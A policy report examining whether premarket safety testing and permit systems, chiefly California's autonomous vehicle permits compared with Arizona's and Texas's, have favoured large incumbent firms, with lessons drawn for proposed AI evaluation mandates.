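# Whether permits for testing autonomous vehicles favoured incumbents, and what that means for AI evaluation mandates

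## How safety testing can favour large firms, and how to tell whether it did

Many governments forbid firms to sell or use certain products until someone has checked that they are safe. Some countries have rules like this for medicines, medical devices, self-driving cars or long-range drones, and governments are now deciding whether to apply them to powerful AI models. A common objection is that expensive tests protect large companies from smaller competitors without making anyone safer. In the United States, the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argued in July that a White House executive order on frontier AI (the most capable models) might in practice have created an "FDA for AI", referring to the Food and Drug Administration, which approves drugs and medical devices. It cited Anthropic's Claude Fable, which returned with new guardrails after weeks off the market, and OpenAI's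 ChatGPT-5.6, which came out late after a reported White House request. If the objection is right, vetting AI models could entrench the companies it is meant to restrain. Older fields of regulation offer a way to check whether safety testing has this effect.

In this report, premarket review is a check by a regulator or certifier that a firm must pass before it sells or uses a product. A permit is official permission to carry out an activity. Some US states issue testing permits, for running autonomous vehicles on public roads during development, and deployment permits, for putting them into public use. A waiver is individual permission to do something that a general rule forbids, such as flying a drone beyond the pilot's sight. An incumbent is a firm already established in a market or already experienced with its regulator. An entrant is a firm trying to enter a market or to obtain its first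 approval. Established firms usually have experience with their regulator, but a century-old carmaker may never have dealt with the office that issues permits for driverless cars.

### Five ways a test can favour a large firm

The simplest way safety testing can favour large firms is through its fixed cost. A test costs much the same however many units a firm sells, so a firm with larger sales pays less per unit. Suppose a regulator requires a test that costs 5 million dollars. A firm that sells 100,000 units pays 50 dollars a unit, while a firm that sells 1,000 units pays 5,000 dollars. If the product sells for 2,000 dollars, the test takes 2.5% of the large firm's revenue but costs the small firm more than it earns from sales. Simplifying the paperwork would not help much. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) points out that the main cost of this kind of regulation lies in the experiments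 that come before the agency's decision, not in the decision itself.

Delay adds a second cost, which the firm has to finance before the product earns anything. In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town (2015) studied coronary stents, the small mesh tubes used to treat narrowed heart arteries. They found that stents sold in both Europe and the United States reached European doctors an average of ten months earlier. They also cite an industry estimate that each month of delay costs 1.6 million dollars, though manufacturers have some reason to overstate the figure. Suppose that both invented firms face ten months of delay at that rate. Each now needs 21 million dollars, including the test, which comes to 210 dollars a unit for the large firm and 21,000 for the small one. If the small firm began with 12 million dollars, it has 7 million left after paying for the test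 and runs out in the fifth month of waiting. The large firm may well lose more in total, because it forgoes larger sales, but it has income from other products.

Experience with the regulator is a subtler advantage, and it can arise even when the regulator has no political leanings and nobody intends it. In *Protection without Capture*, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter (2004) models drug approval as a decision about when to stop watching evidence of harm accumulate. The harm observed by time *t* is *X(t) = μt + σz(t)*, where *μ* is the true danger of the product, *z(t)* is random noise and *σ* sets the size of the noise. Approval is hard to reverse and a bad one damages the agency's reputation, so the regulator benefits from waiting for more data, but benefits less as it becomes more certain. It starts out more certain about a firm with many past applications, so that firm waits less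 time for approval, even if its safety record is somewhat below average.

The drug data fit the model fairly well. *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* (Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues, 2004) analysed 766 new drugs submitted to the FDA between 1979 and 2000. After 15 months of review, the agency had approved over 40 per cent of the applications from the largest firms and 15 per cent of those from small ones. Familiarity, measured by the number of a firm's earlier submissions, accounted for 30 to 55 per cent of the large firms' advantage. A firm with thirty earlier submissions could expect a review 15 to 18 months shorter than a firm with one. The study found no consistent support for political influence as the cause, but its test was weak because it applied lobbying figures from only 1997 and 1998 to the whole period. It also does not cover firms that gave up before applying,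 which may account for much of the disadvantage. The pattern is open to dispute, because an earlier study by Mary Olson found that the advantage had disappeared in what were then recent years.

A reviewer's discretion over how many questions to ask can favour large firms, because a reviewer who cannot see a product's quality directly may treat the firm's size, research budget or standing as a sign of it. A study of 884 drug applications from 1990 to 2004, quoted in the Overcoming Bias blog post *FDA Serves Status*, found that drugs from firms in the top 15 per cent for scientific standing spent roughly 200 days less in review than drugs from a firm of median standing. In the study's interpretation, this had less to do with the quality of the particular drug than with the firm's standing. An entrant can therefore meet every written requirement and still spend months longer in review.

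Finally, the firms under a rule may help to shape it or keep it, even if they didn't want it at first. Carpenter quotes the economist Kip Viscusi on the US workplace standard for cotton dust. Viscusi said that once the large textile firms had paid to comply, they stopped asking for changes, because the same expense now made it harder for new firms to enter the market.

### From suspicion to theory

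In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the University of Chicago economist George Stigler argued that an industry as a rule acquires its own regulation, which then operates mainly for the industry's benefit. He reasoned that only the firms organise, because each firm gains a great deal from a favourable rule while each voter loses very little. Firms prefer barriers to entry over cash subsidies, since a subsidy attracts newcomers who take a share of it. Stigler noted that the US airline regulator had not admitted one new trunk carrier since 1938, and that the number of licensed interstate truckers fell from about 20,800 in 1945 to about 15,900 in 1959 while the freight they carried grew immensely. Economists now call this regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never used the phrase.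 The article is only indirect evidence about safety tests, because airline routes and trucking certificates rationed entry without testing anything. Its statistics on occupational licensing were also, by Stigler's own account, not robust. Regulation sometimes favoured smaller firms, as in 1959, when oil import quotas gave the smallest refineries 11.4 per cent of their daily input and the largest 3.8 per cent. Moss and Carpenter, reviewing later research, conclude that capture comes in degrees and that compelling evidence no longer supports the extreme diagnoses.

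A dominant firm can also gain from a rule that costs it money. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compared this with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss until its competitors close. Raising competitors' costs requires no period of losses, and it works even if every competitor survives, because firms with higher costs produce less and the price rises. One of their examples is a mandatory product standard, which may shut out rivals at almost no cost to the dominant firm. The strategy is profitable if the price rises by more than the dominant firm's average cost does. If buyers will pay nearly anything, the price rises by almost as much as the small firms' marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit. The model fits a premarket test imperfectly. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, note that the early theory dealt with variable costs, which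 rise with output. A one-off test is a fixed cost that doesn't change the cost of the next unit, so it harms competition mostly by keeping firms out or driving them out. Salop and Scheffman offer a theory but no measured case, so their paper doesn't show how often firms use this strategy.

Critics of premarket review still cite a 1973 study by Sam Peltzman. In 1962 Congress began to require proof that a new drug was effective as well as safe, and Peltzman compared the years before and after. According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic magazine profile, he found that the law halved the number of new drugs introduced each year, doubled the cost of developing one and did nothing to reduce the share of ineffective drugs. The profile puts the net cost at 300 to 400 million dollars a year in sickness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented. A before-and-after comparison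 in one country cannot easily rule out the effects of other changes in the 1960s, and a fall in the total number of drugs does not show which firms introduced fewer. Other research offers some evidence on that. Carpenter cites a 1990 finding by Thomas that the law cut innovation more among small firms than among large ones. Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, likewise reported that drug innovation had become more concentrated in large multinationals as regulation raised its cost and risk.

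### How a test can help an unknown firm

Safety testing may also help lesser-known firms. A buyer who has never heard of a firm has little reason to believe its claims about its own product, and a pass from a trusted examiner can stand in for the missing reputation. *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence* (Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff, 2009) models how this might work. Neither the firm nor the regulator knows the product's true quality, though the firm has the better guess. The regulator sets a stricter standard than the firm would and can veto the product, so the firm runs more experiments than it otherwise would. Buyers then face less uncertainty about the products that reach the market. In the model, they switch from their current product sooner if the alternative has been tested than if it is untested but equally good, sometimes even if the untested one looks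 slightly better at first.

That could help entrants, but the model concerns products and doesn't include firm size, so the benefit to small firms is an inference, and they would still have to be able to afford the test. The model also leaves out some of the costs of regulation, and its result holds only if buyers trust the regulator and can see the results of the test. The closest evidence the paper cites is on occupational licensing. Law and Marks found that licences helped minority workers in some occupations because a credential replaced employers' prejudiced guesses about ability. Carpenter and his co-authors also argue that studies like Peltzman's, which count only the safety benefits of a test, miss the value of the confidence it creates.

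### Telling whether it happened

The fact that a market has few firms doesn't by itself prove that safety testing favoured the large ones. Some technologies need so much capital that only a few firms would attempt them under any rules. Carpenter and Ezell note that the computing cost of training the most advanced AI models has been rising quickly, and may leave a small number of dominant developers whatever governments do. They also suspect that premarket review is easier to operate in industries that already have few firms, so concentration may lead to review rather than result from it. An advantage for large firms doesn't prove capture either, because Carpenter's neutral regulator also produces one. The same caution applies to AI, where critics suspect the leading developers of favouring rules that only they can meet.

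Comparing with a more lightly regulated place is a better guide. If the technology is the same and demand is similar, but entrants are scarce under strict rules and common under loose ones, the rules are a plausible cause. Grennan and Town could compare American and European medical device law this way because, they argue, the difference arose from political history and was unrelated to demand for the devices. US states are harder to compare because companies choose where to test, and they may choose a state for its weather or its engineers.

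Comparing one place before and after a rule change removes some of those differences. *Peltzman Revisited* looks at US generic drugs after 2017, when lower regulatory barriers were followed by significantly more entry and lower prices, and Rogers has studied what happened when US regulators relaxed the requirements for certain medical devices. The weakness of this method is that regulators tend to relax a rule once they think the product is safe, and by then the market may have been changing anyway.

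Each exit has to be judged by its cause. A firm leaving because it cannot pay for a test supports the objection that testing favours large firms. A firm leaving because its product failed the test is evidence that the test worked, and one leaving for lack of customers is not evidence either way. Company announcements often do not make clear which of these happened, so a count of exits is of little use without the reasons for them.

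Another measure is the number of injuries, crashes or deaths for a given amount of use. Without it, nobody can tell whether a rule that reduced competition also improved safety. Reported accidents are an imperfect measure because people report more when asked to. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises Peltzman's later view, in which he accepts that a regulation may be good for health or safety on balance and still burden small innovators more than established firms. The objection to testing holds fully only if entrants disappear and harm stays the same.

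Any test of whether regulation favoured large firms has to separate a firm's size from its order of arrival. Carpenter's model predicts that the first firms to bring a treatment for a disease will get faster approval than later ones, even if the later product is better, because patients press the regulator less urgently once they have something to take. The FDA approved the AIDS drug AZT in 1987, and arguably superior drugs that followed waited longer, at least until 1992. *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation* (Zucker, 2010) shows that either regulatory capture or this drop in patient pressure could produce the pattern. Large firms often arrive first because they have the money to, so the two advantages are hard to distinguish in the data, although a start-up can arrive before a large firm. The remedies also differ, because a subsidised test would help a small firm with its costs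 but would not speed up a latecomer's review.

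## California's autonomous vehicle permits and who obtained them

California has required a permit for testing autonomous vehicles on public roads since 2014, and its records give an unusually full list of the firms that entered and left the field. A company that wants to carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel must pass through three stages at the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and get permission from the California Public Utilities Commission. The fees are small at every stage, so any advantage for large firms would come from the time, staff and test driving required.

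### The permit ladder

The lowest level of permit allows a company to test with a trained driver in the driver's seat. Its rules took effect on 16 September 2014, according to Paso Robles Daily News' *DMV authorizes WeRide to test driverless vehicles in San Jose*. When California issued the first permits, Government Technology reported that each company needed at least $5 million of insurance. Test drivers could have no more than one penalty point in three years and no drink-driving conviction in ten.

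Both conditions remain in the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the rules now in force. A testing permit costs $3,600, lasts two years and covers up to 10 vehicles and 20 drivers, and each additional set of 10 vehicles and 20 drivers costs $50. A firm with 10 cars pays $360 per car, while a firm with 100 pays about $40. The smaller firm pays about nine times as much per car, but a $3,600 fee is unlikely to deter a firm that can afford to build a self-driving car.

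The insurance rule requires a firm to show that it could pay 5 million dollars in damages. This is less severe than it sounds, because the firm can use an insurance policy, a surety bond (another company's guarantee of payment) or a certificate of self-insurance. A start-up will normally have to buy a policy or a bond. A company with large reserves may be able to insure itself and save the premium, which gives larger firms a modest advantage.

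The paperwork is more burdensome. The applicant must list every car with its identification number, licence plate and software version, name every test driver, and describe its driver training course. It must already have tested the cars under controlled conditions that resemble the roads it wants to use. If it later adds a car, drops a driver or replaces a stolen plate, it must file a revised application and pay 70 dollars. In a December 2025 comment letter, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, an industry association, called the broad wording of this update requirement a potentially onerous burden and asked how the DMV would process so many updates.

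The DMV has 10 business days to tell an applicant whether its documents are complete. It then reviews their substance, and the order sets no deadline for that review. Without a deadline, firms that the regulator already knows could get through faster, as large drug companies did at the FDA, but California's figures on permit holders don't include the review times needed to check this.

Since 2 April 2018 companies have also been able to apply for the two higher-level permits, for driverless testing and deployment. Justia's *California Code of Regulations* lists the earlier fee for driverless testing as another 3,600 dollars for up to 10 vehicles. The company also had to keep a communication link with each car, train remote operators and write a plan explaining to police how to deal with a vehicle that has no driver. A company may give the public free rides in test vehicles but cannot charge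 fares until deployment, so it has to fund all its testing from other sources. A division of a rich company may be able to tolerate this, but a start-up has to keep persuading investors to fund it.

The DMV decides whether a vehicle may drive itself, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may use it to carry passengers, as it does for limousine and ride-hailing firms. The commission has pilot permits, which do not allow the company to charge passengers, and deployment permits, which do. Each type has one version for vehicles with a safety driver and another for vehicles without one. Companies do not need a commission permit to deliver goods.

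A second regulator also gives opponents a second chance to object. The California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing, reports that in January 2023 the San Francisco County Transportation Authority asked the commission to reject the robotaxi company Waymo's request to operate commercially throughout the city, citing emergency calls about autonomous vehicles that had blocked traffic. The commission approved the request that August. Waymo belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, so in this case the delay affected one of the best-funded firms in the industry.

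### What the 2026 rules added

Until 28 April 2026, a company did not have to drive any set distance before applying for a higher permit. On that date the California DMV adopted new rules, which its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) presents as the most comprehensive in the country. A manufacturer now tests with a safety driver, then without a driver, and only then applies for deployment. It must complete 50,000 test miles at each testing stage for light vehicles, and 500,000 for vehicles weighing 10,001 pounds or more.

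The rules make the minimum somewhat harder to meet than the round number suggests. Only miles that the car drives itself count. To qualify for driverless testing, the firm must drive them on public roads throughout its operational design domain, meaning the places, speeds, hours and weather in which it wants approval to drive, so a company that wants to operate at night and in fog must drive some of its miles in those conditions. Vehicles that go no faster than 25 miles an hour need only 10,000 miles. Truck companies may count up to 400,000 miles driven in other states toward their first 500,000, if they submit the reports that California would have required. Aurora and Kodiak, two developers of autonomous trucks, received the first truck testing permits in August, days after the Teamsters union sued to have the rules repealed (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already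 testing*).

Applicants must also describe their safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk. The description covers how the company tests its software, maintains its vehicles, guards against hackers, responds to a crash and manages safety in general. Even the lowest permit requires this description, so a newcomer now has to write it before its first test car can drive itself on a public road. The DMV may show the description to outside experts. A company with a safety department can mostly summarise work it has already done, while a team of a dozen engineers may have to take two of them off the product to write the description.

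The DMV did soften the demand. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that no single safety standard exists for automated driving, so a firm may choose its own methods as long as it sets them out clearly. The firm need not submit all its supporting evidence. The DMV also dropped a plan to make firms file an updated safety case within 10 business days of any material change. After further complaints from industry, it gave up individual permits for remote assistants, who advise a stuck car without steering it. It also stopped collecting reports of disengagements, the moments in testing when someone switches off the automated system because of a failure or a safety concern. Although the DMV kept the mileage minimums, these concessions help every applicant, and probably help small firms most, since they have fewer people to fill in forms.

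A firm that already has a driverless testing permit must drive another 25,000 miles with a safety driver, or 250,000 for heavy trucks, and resubmit its safety case whenever it wants to make a substantial change. The California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) lists such changes, including a new vehicle model, area or type of road, different hours, and a top speed more than 15 miles an hour higher. SVLG objected in particular that a change of make or model would trigger the 250,000-mile requirement.

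The 25,000-mile rule for expansions may matter more to an entrant than the first 50,000 miles. Small companies tend to begin in one district and add others as they raise money. A firm that expands four times, with a separate application each time, has to drive 100,000 extra miles with someone at the wheel. A rich firm can apply for a whole county at the start and make fewer applications. Companies that held driverless permits before April don't have to apply for an original permit again, so the 50,000-mile minimum for driverless testing applies only to later entrants. The older holders still face the 25,000-mile rule when they expand.

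Driverless vehicles bring a staffing cost as well. Since July 2026, a company with light driverless vehicles has had to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds whenever a vehicle is on the road. There are 168 hours in a week, so staffing the line around the clock takes more than four full-time workers. That is nearly one worker for every two vehicles at a company with 10 cars, but a very small expense for a company with 1,000. A small firm can reduce the cost by testing only during the day, but it then needs a permit change before it can test at night.

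### How long the miles take

The effect of a mileage minimum depends on the size of the fleet. The table below assumes that each light vehicle drives itself 100 miles per working day, and each truck 400 miles, since trucks spend most of their time on highways. Ten vehicles is a realistic small fleet. *Autonomous Vehicles* (Soriano, 2019), a presentation by the DMV's deputy director, reports 831 test vehicles among 63 permit holders, an average of about 13 each.

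| Requirement | Fleet of 10 | Fleet of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Light vehicles, 50,000 miles (one stage) | 50 working days | 5 working days |
| Light vehicles, both testing stages | 100 working days | 10 working days |
| Light vehicles, 25,000 miles for a permit change | 25 working days | 2.5 working days |
| Trucks, 500,000 miles (one stage) | 125 working days | 12.5 working days |
| Trucks, both testing stages | 250 working days | 25 working days |

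The small firm with light vehicles thus needs about 20 weeks of driving, while the large one needs two. For trucks, the small firm needs close to a year and the large one five weeks. Real fleets would take longer, because cars break down and engineers take them off the road to change the software. If a start-up spends 1 million dollars a month, 18 extra weeks cost it about 4 million, far more than any fee.

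Not all of that is a cost of regulation, because no sensible company would take the driver out of a car that had barely been tested. Permit holders drove 3,945,171 test miles with a safety driver in the year to November 2024, according to the California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025). The 50,000-mile minimum is 1.3 per cent of that total. It is probably a small burden for a firm building a general robotaxi. It is a larger burden for a firm whose vehicles repeat a short, simple route at ordinary speeds, because its engineers may have learned what they need long before they reach 50,000 miles.

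The required mileage is small for Waymo, the market leader. According to the Assembly's figures, Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between the start of 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, or about 61,000 miles a day. Not all of those miles would qualify, since a firm that wants to expand has to drive with a safety driver in the new area, but they suggest how quickly a fleet of that size could meet the requirement.

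### What the DMV estimated

California requires an agency that proposes a rule to consider what it will cost businesses, including small ones. In its initial statement of reasons, the DMV acknowledged that the rules may affect manufacturers that are small businesses, but it gave no figure for the cost. It said nobody had yet presented an alternative that would be easier on small businesses. It did not expect any manufacturer to find the fees prohibitive, because the fees were not changing. It had no evidence that the rules would harm business, and it expected a positive effect as more manufacturers came to the state.

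The argument about fees is correct but irrelevant, because the 2026 rules leave the fees unchanged and add requirements for test miles, a safety case and emergency staff. The DMV did not estimate what those requirements would cost companies, though it estimated its own costs at $2.7 million in the first year and $2.2 million a year after that.

This rough estimate for a newcomer with 10 cars uses invented but plausible prices. If a test car costs 600 dollars a day to run, including the driver or, later, the remote staff, and the two testing stages take 1,000 car-days, testing costs 600,000 dollars. Two engineers spend a year on the safety case and other documents, which costs 500,000 dollars. Insurance costs 200,000 dollars and the two testing permits cost 7,200 dollars. The total is about 1.3 million dollars, of which roughly half of one per cent goes to the state in permit fees.

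A start-up with 100 engineers who cost 250,000 dollars each spends 25 million a year on salaries, so the estimated 1.3 million for permits would equal about 5 per cent of one year's payroll. General Motors reportedly spent more than 10 billion dollars on its robotaxi subsidiary, Cruise, before it stopped funding the service. Even a large error in the estimate would not make permits the main expense of developing a robotaxi. For a university spin-off with 2 million dollars, however, 1.3 million is most of what it has. If California's rules keep any companies out, they are likely to be of that size, and they may be missing from the DMV's lists because they never applied.

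### Permit holders over time

The sources disagree about how many companies have held permits. According to the Assembly's paper, 36 companies now have a permit to test with a driver, down from a high of 58. The peak must have been higher, even counting only active permits. Soriano's presentation lists 63 active permits in September 2019, out of 68 that the DMV had issued. By that December there were 65, according to Streetsblog California's *DMV to Allow Testing of Autonomous Light Duty Trucks on CA Roads* (2019). The figure of 58 may come from a later year, since the trade publication CollisionWeek reported 55 at what appears to be the beginning of 2021.

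| Date | Testing with a driver | Driverless testing | Deployment | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 63 | 1 | not given | Soriano |
| December 2019 | 65 | 1 | not given | Streetsblog California |
| Early 2021 | 55 | 6 | not given | CollisionWeek |
| January 2025 | 31 | 6 | 3 | California DMV |
| June 2026 | 36 | 6 | unclear | California Assembly |

If the peak was 65, the number of companies has fallen by 45 per cent rather than the 38 per cent that the Assembly's figures imply. Most of the fall came between 2021 and 2025, when the main testing rules changed little. The mileage minimums cannot have caused it, because they did not exist yet. The number had risen again by June 2026, but the new rules were then only six weeks old and could hardly have had much effect.

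The California DMV (2025) listed 30 permit holders in March 2025, and 21 of them were among the 68 companies in Soriano's presentation. At least four others are successors of companies in the presentation: Apollo belongs to Baidu, Mobileye to Intel and Woven Planet to Toyota, while Motional began as a joint venture of the parts supplier Aptiv. So at least 25 of the 68, or 37 per cent, were still on the list, either themselves or through a successor.

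Large companies did no better than the rest at keeping their permits. The 2019 list included nine long-established American, European and Japanese carmakers, counting General Motors through Cruise and Toyota through its research institute. By 2025, only Mercedes-Benz, Nissan and Toyota remained. Volkswagen, BMW, Honda, Ford, Subaru and General Motors had left the list, as had Apple, Samsung and Bosch. The start-ups Nuro, Helm.ai, Imagry and Gatik were still on it. If permit costs had driven companies out, one would expect small companies to have left rather than large ones such as Volkswagen.

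Acquisitions account for several of the missing firms. Aurora bought Uber's self-driving unit, Woven Planet bought Lyft's, and Cruise bought a start-up called Voyage. Argo AI closed in 2022 after Ford and Volkswagen withdrew their money. The cost of developing the technology and doubts about when it would become profitable explain these exits better than the price of a permit does. For many of the smaller firms, the DMV's lists don't include a reason, so a few of them may have found the rules too burdensome.

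In the year to November 2024, 20 permit holders did no testing on public roads, and nine companies withdrew from the programme. If all 20 were among the 31 that still held permits in January 2025, only 11 of those 31 had used them that year. Having so many idle permits suggests that keeping one costs little. It also means that far fewer firms were competing than held permits.

Test miles are a better measure of activity, and they are concentrated. Companies with testing permits drove more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). The announcement doesn't break this total down by company, but part of the distribution follows from the permits. Driverless cars covered 4.192 million of those miles, and only six companies had permission to test without a driver. One sixth of the permit holders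 therefore drove nearly half of all the test miles, even before counting the miles they drove with someone at the wheel. A year earlier, the driverless share was 12 per cent. These totals exclude deployment miles, so they understate Waymo's lead.

### Who reached the upper rungs

Eight companies have held permits to test without a driver. Six were on the DMV's list in March 2025: Waymo, Zoox, Apollo, Nuro, AutoX and WeRide. Cruise and Pony.ai had earlier lost theirs after crashes. Four of the eight had rich parent companies: Alphabet (Waymo), Amazon (Zoox), General Motors (Cruise) and Baidu (Apollo). Zoox was still independent when it obtained its first testing permit, and Amazon bought it in 2020. Nuro, AutoX, WeRide and Pony.ai were independent start-ups, although some raised very large sums from investors.

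Fewer start-ups got as far as deployment. The three companies on the deployment list in March 2025 were Waymo, Nuro and Mercedes-Benz. The Mercedes-Benz permit covered a system that drives on highways at up to 40 miles an hour but needs a human ready to take over. Cruise had also obtained a deployment permit, and of the four companies, only Nuro has no large corporation behind it. The Assembly's paper counts one or two companies with a current deployment permit but elsewhere calls Waymo the only one.

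| Company | Backing | Highest permit obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Alphabet | Deployment |
| Cruise | General Motors | Deployment (since lost) |
| Mercedes-Benz | Established carmaker | Deployment, with a human ready to take over |
| Nuro | Independent start-up | Deployment |
| Zoox | Amazon | Driverless testing |
| Apollo | Baidu | Driverless testing |
| AutoX, WeRide | Independent start-ups | Driverless testing |
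| Pony.ai | Independent start-up | Driverless testing (since lost) |

In the table, half of the companies that reached driverless testing had a rich parent, compared with three of the four that reached deployment. This is weak evidence that permits favour firms with money, because four firms are too few for a percentage to mean much, and money would have helped just as much if California had never issued a permit. A driverless service needs hundreds of vehicles, depots, detailed maps and years of engineering before it earns anything. The ban on fares during testing makes that wait longer and is the part of the old system most likely to have hurt independent firms, but a count of California permits cannot separate the ban's effect from the cost of the technology itself.

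### Tesla and Nuro

Size and early entry were not enough to secure the more advanced permits. Tesla holds the fifth testing permit the DMV issued and is worth far more than most of its rivals, but in March 2025 it still had only the permit for testing with a driver. It has reported no autonomous test miles in California since 2019 and, according to the latest reports, has not applied to test without a driver.

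Tesla's customers have driven enormous distances with the driver-assistance software it sells as Full Self-Driving, but those miles don't help it in California because the software needs constant human supervision. The DMV's permits cover only systems at Level 3 or above on the standard industry scale, where the car performs the whole task of driving in at least some conditions. Companies don't report miles driven below that level or get credit for them. When the DMV proposed the new rules, Tesla objected to the minimum mileage, which would make it start counting almost from zero.

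Meanwhile, Tesla runs a ride service in the San Francisco Bay Area with its own employees at the wheel. It uses the kind of permit that the Public Utilities Commission gives to chauffeur companies, which involves no check of the driving software. The ride may look much like a robotaxi test to a passenger, but it is legally a car with a driver.

The expense of the miles can hardly be what stops Tesla, since 100 of its cars would complete 50,000 miles in a week on the assumptions used above. Tesla may prefer not to register its software as an autonomous system because it would then have to report failures to the DMV, or the software may not have been ready to drive alone on California's streets. The public record doesn't settle which. Either way, the rules have held back a very large company that did not want to follow the prescribed steps, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they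 protected large firms.

Nuro got its permit much later, the 28th issued, and advanced much further. It started with small delivery vehicles that had no room for passengers. The DMV's rules didn't let autonomous vehicles make commercial deliveries until December 2019, when the DMV allowed it for vehicles under 10,001 pounds. A year later Nuro became the first company to obtain a deployment permit, ahead of Waymo and Cruise. Because it carried goods, it didn't need permission from the Public Utilities Commission.

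Nuro also sought approval for limited operations. In March 2025 its deployment permit covered two counties south of San Francisco, in fair weather, at speeds of 25 to 35 miles an hour. It could test one vehicle model without a driver in ten towns, and a newer model in four of them at up to 45 miles an hour. Waymo's permit at the time covered much of the Bay Area and Los Angeles in all weather and at all speeds, though the DMV has since barred it from freeways, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026). The DMV approves a particular vehicle for particular places and conditions, so a small company could seek approval for a slow vehicle in a small area and have less to prove. Under the 2026 rules Nuro would have needed 50,000 miles at each stage, or 10,000 for a vehicle limited to 25 miles an hour, and then 25,000 more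 for each major change to its driverless testing.

Nuro did not gain a large market even though the regulator had given it a deployment permit. By September 2025 Waymo was carrying 1.37 million passengers a month in California, and it is now unclear whether Nuro's permit is still active.

Tesla has moved faster in neighbouring Nevada than in California. In August 2026 Nevada authorised it to run up to 5,000 fully autonomous vehicles in Clark County, which includes Las Vegas, during its first 12 months there. Waymo and Aviari each received permission for up to 1,000 at the same meeting, according to the Nevada Department of Business & Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026).

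## Arizona, Texas and other states with lighter rules

If California's permits explain why so few companies carry passengers there without a driver, states that require less should have more operators, and more small ones. FreightWaves' *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?* quotes a lawyer for the industry who counts at least 26 states with a lighter approach. Arizona and Texas make the best comparison, because Arizona has had light rules for about a decade and Texas now publishes the number of driverless vehicles each company has registered.

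### Arizona's self-certification

Arizona never set up a tiered permit system. In August 2015 Governor Doug Ducey ordered state agencies to support testing, and a company with an employee at the wheel needed little beyond ordinary registration and insurance. A second order, on 1 March 2018, required companies running cars with nobody at the wheel to send the state transportation department a written statement that each car met federal safety standards or had an exemption, could obey traffic law, and would bring itself to a safe stop if the system failed. This is self-certification, in which the company vouches for its own car and no official tests it first. The legislature made this arrangement law in 2021.

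Waymo opened its driverless service in the Phoenix suburbs to the public in October 2020, almost three years before California let it charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco. Arizona's light rules probably helped it start early. But they have not produced many competitors, and Waymo is still by far the largest driverless operator in Phoenix.

### Uber and the death in Tempe

In December 2016 Uber put self-driving Volvos on the streets of San Francisco, with employees at the wheel, and refused to apply for a testing permit. It argued that the cars needed constant human monitoring, so they were not autonomous under California law, which is close to Tesla's position today. Eno Center for Transportation's *California Prepares Driverless Testing Regulations for the Next Wave of AVs* (2017) gives the permit fee at the time as $150. That can hardly have mattered to a company that investors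 valued at more than $60 billion. Within a week the DMV cancelled the registrations of 16 cars. Uber sent them to Arizona, where Ducey welcomed the company and criticised California for regulating too much. Uber obtained a California permit the following March but made Arizona a main centre of its testing.

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's Volvos struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates major transport accidents, reported in late 2019 that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classed her first as a vehicle, then variously as an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber's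 engineers had also added a one-second delay before emergency manoeuvres, to avoid braking for false alarms, and had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while their software drove. The safety driver was therefore the last protection, and she was looking at her phone. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one some months earlier.

The board gave the driver's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. It also faulted Arizona for insufficient oversight. It recommended that the state require companies to submit an application before testing, including a plan for managing the risk of crashes and inattentive drivers, and that it have experts review the applications.

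Ducey suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, and Uber closed its Arizona programme that May and laid off about 300 people. It let its California permit lapse, resumed testing on a smaller scale in Pittsburgh, and agreed in December 2020 to sell the unit to Aurora. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. Arizona continued to let other companies self-certify.

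Uber left Arizona because of a safety failure, so its exit is not evidence of how burdensome rules are. A California permit probably would not have saved Herzberg either, because Uber held one at the time for the same kind of Volvo. California checked a company's insurance and its drivers' training and records, but it did not check whether the software could recognise a pedestrian. Under a review like the one the board wanted, regulators might at least have questioned leaving one person alone to watch the road for hours.

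### Texas before and after its 2025 law

Texas let companies operate autonomous vehicles without state authorisation for longer than most states did. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Automated Vehicle (AV) Testing and Operation Support* summarises the older law, under which a vehicle could drive itself on the highways if it complied with state and federal law, carried a recording device, and was registered and insured.

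Texas's Senate Bill 2807 took effect on 1 September 2025, but the state began to enforce its main requirement only on 28 May 2026, once the detailed rules were ready. TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, the state motor vehicle department's guide to the law, lists what a company must do before it carries goods or passengers commercially without a human driver. The company must give its contact details, acknowledge a statement about its vehicles, and certify that it has given the state police a plan for emergency crews. The statement covers much the same ground as the old law, and adds that the vehicles can reach a safe condition if the driving system fails. The authorisation is free, doesn't expire and has no minimum mileage. The company must report material changes within 30 days, whereas California may require another 25,000 test miles after such a change.

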